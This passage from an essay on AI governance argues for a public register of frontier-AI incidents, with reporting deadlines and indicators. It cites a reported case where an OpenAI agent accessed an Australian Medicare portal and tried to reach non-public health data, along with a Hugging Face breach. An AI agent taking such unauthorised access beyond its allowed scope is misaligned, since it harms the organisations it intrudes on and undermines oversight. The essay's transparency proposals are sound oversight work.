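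Public disclosure then let others apply more pressure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an urgent review, and a senator's later request produced the documents that revealed the nine-day delay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese complaining that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government. Without publication, voters could not have judged either OpenAI's delay or the government's.

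Opponents also worry that disclosure would alarm people. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed that the impact was "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites as apparently normal. But according to the account based on the November documents, the agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A public record needs room for corrections, because frightening headlines can exaggerate a small breach and early reassurances can be wrong.

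The best argument for a public right may be that self-reporting has a poor record so far. NDTV notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Under a confidential reporting system, officials could investigate such omissions, but researchers would have no official list to compare with their own findings.

### A design that could work

The most defensible public right to know about frontier AI risk would include a public incident register and a few common indicators. Specialists would get more detail, and outside reviewers would check all of the information. The deadlines below are a starting point.

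| Audience | What it would receive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected organisation | What it needs to find and repair the damage | Immediately after discovery, through a named contact |
| Regulator | Full incident records, test results and internal-use reports | Incidents within 72 hours, the rest quarterly |
| Vetted researchers | Test methods and incident data, under a confidentiality agreement | On request |
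| Public | Register entries and common indicators | Entries within 30 days of discovery, indicators quarterly |

Each register entry would give the dates when the event happened, when it was discovered and when those affected were notified. It would also record what kind of action the model took, whether its safeguards were on, what harm followed and who found the incident first. The duty would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system and any serious loss of control inside the company, even if nobody was hurt.

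Under these rules, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by August 12, and the public by September 11. The regulator could postpone an entry while a flaw remained unrepaired, but it would publish a notice of the delay. The developer and the victim shouldn't be able to agree privately to postpone an entry. In September, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He reasonably wanted to finish the repairs first, but victims can also want to avoid embarrassment.

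The indicators could be:

- the typical time from an incident to its discovery;
- the share of agent activity that the developer reviewed;
- the share of incidents that outsiders found first;
- the share of outside testers' attacks that got past the safeguards.

The third would make it riskier for a company to hide incidents, because any that a researcher later uncovered would count against the company. None of the four would measure the chance of catastrophe. A regulator would also have to define terms such as "incident" and "attack" before anyone could compare companies.

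An outside examiner should concentrate on the cases a company decided not to publish. Suppose a developer dismissed 200 cases in a year and was wrong about 10 of them. An examiner who picked 40 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake, and could then look at the rest more closely.

The developer shouldn't pay the examiner directly. ARI proposes that government examiners do all the work at first, because a healthy market of independent firms doesn't yet exist. If private firms later took on some of it, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face breach on the same day that OpenAI published its account, so companies can give outsiders meaningful access when they choose to.

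Employees and companies may still hesitate to report mistakes to a body that can fine them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects safety reports through an independent third party. A similar body could collect reports of near misses and publish the lessons without names, while serious intrusions would go on the public register.

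A state could set up most of this, but victims may live anywhere. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The duty to notify affected organisations should therefore apply wherever they are, and anyone should be able to submit an incident to the register. A foreign agency that found an unexplained intrusion could then ask all developers covered by the law to check their records.
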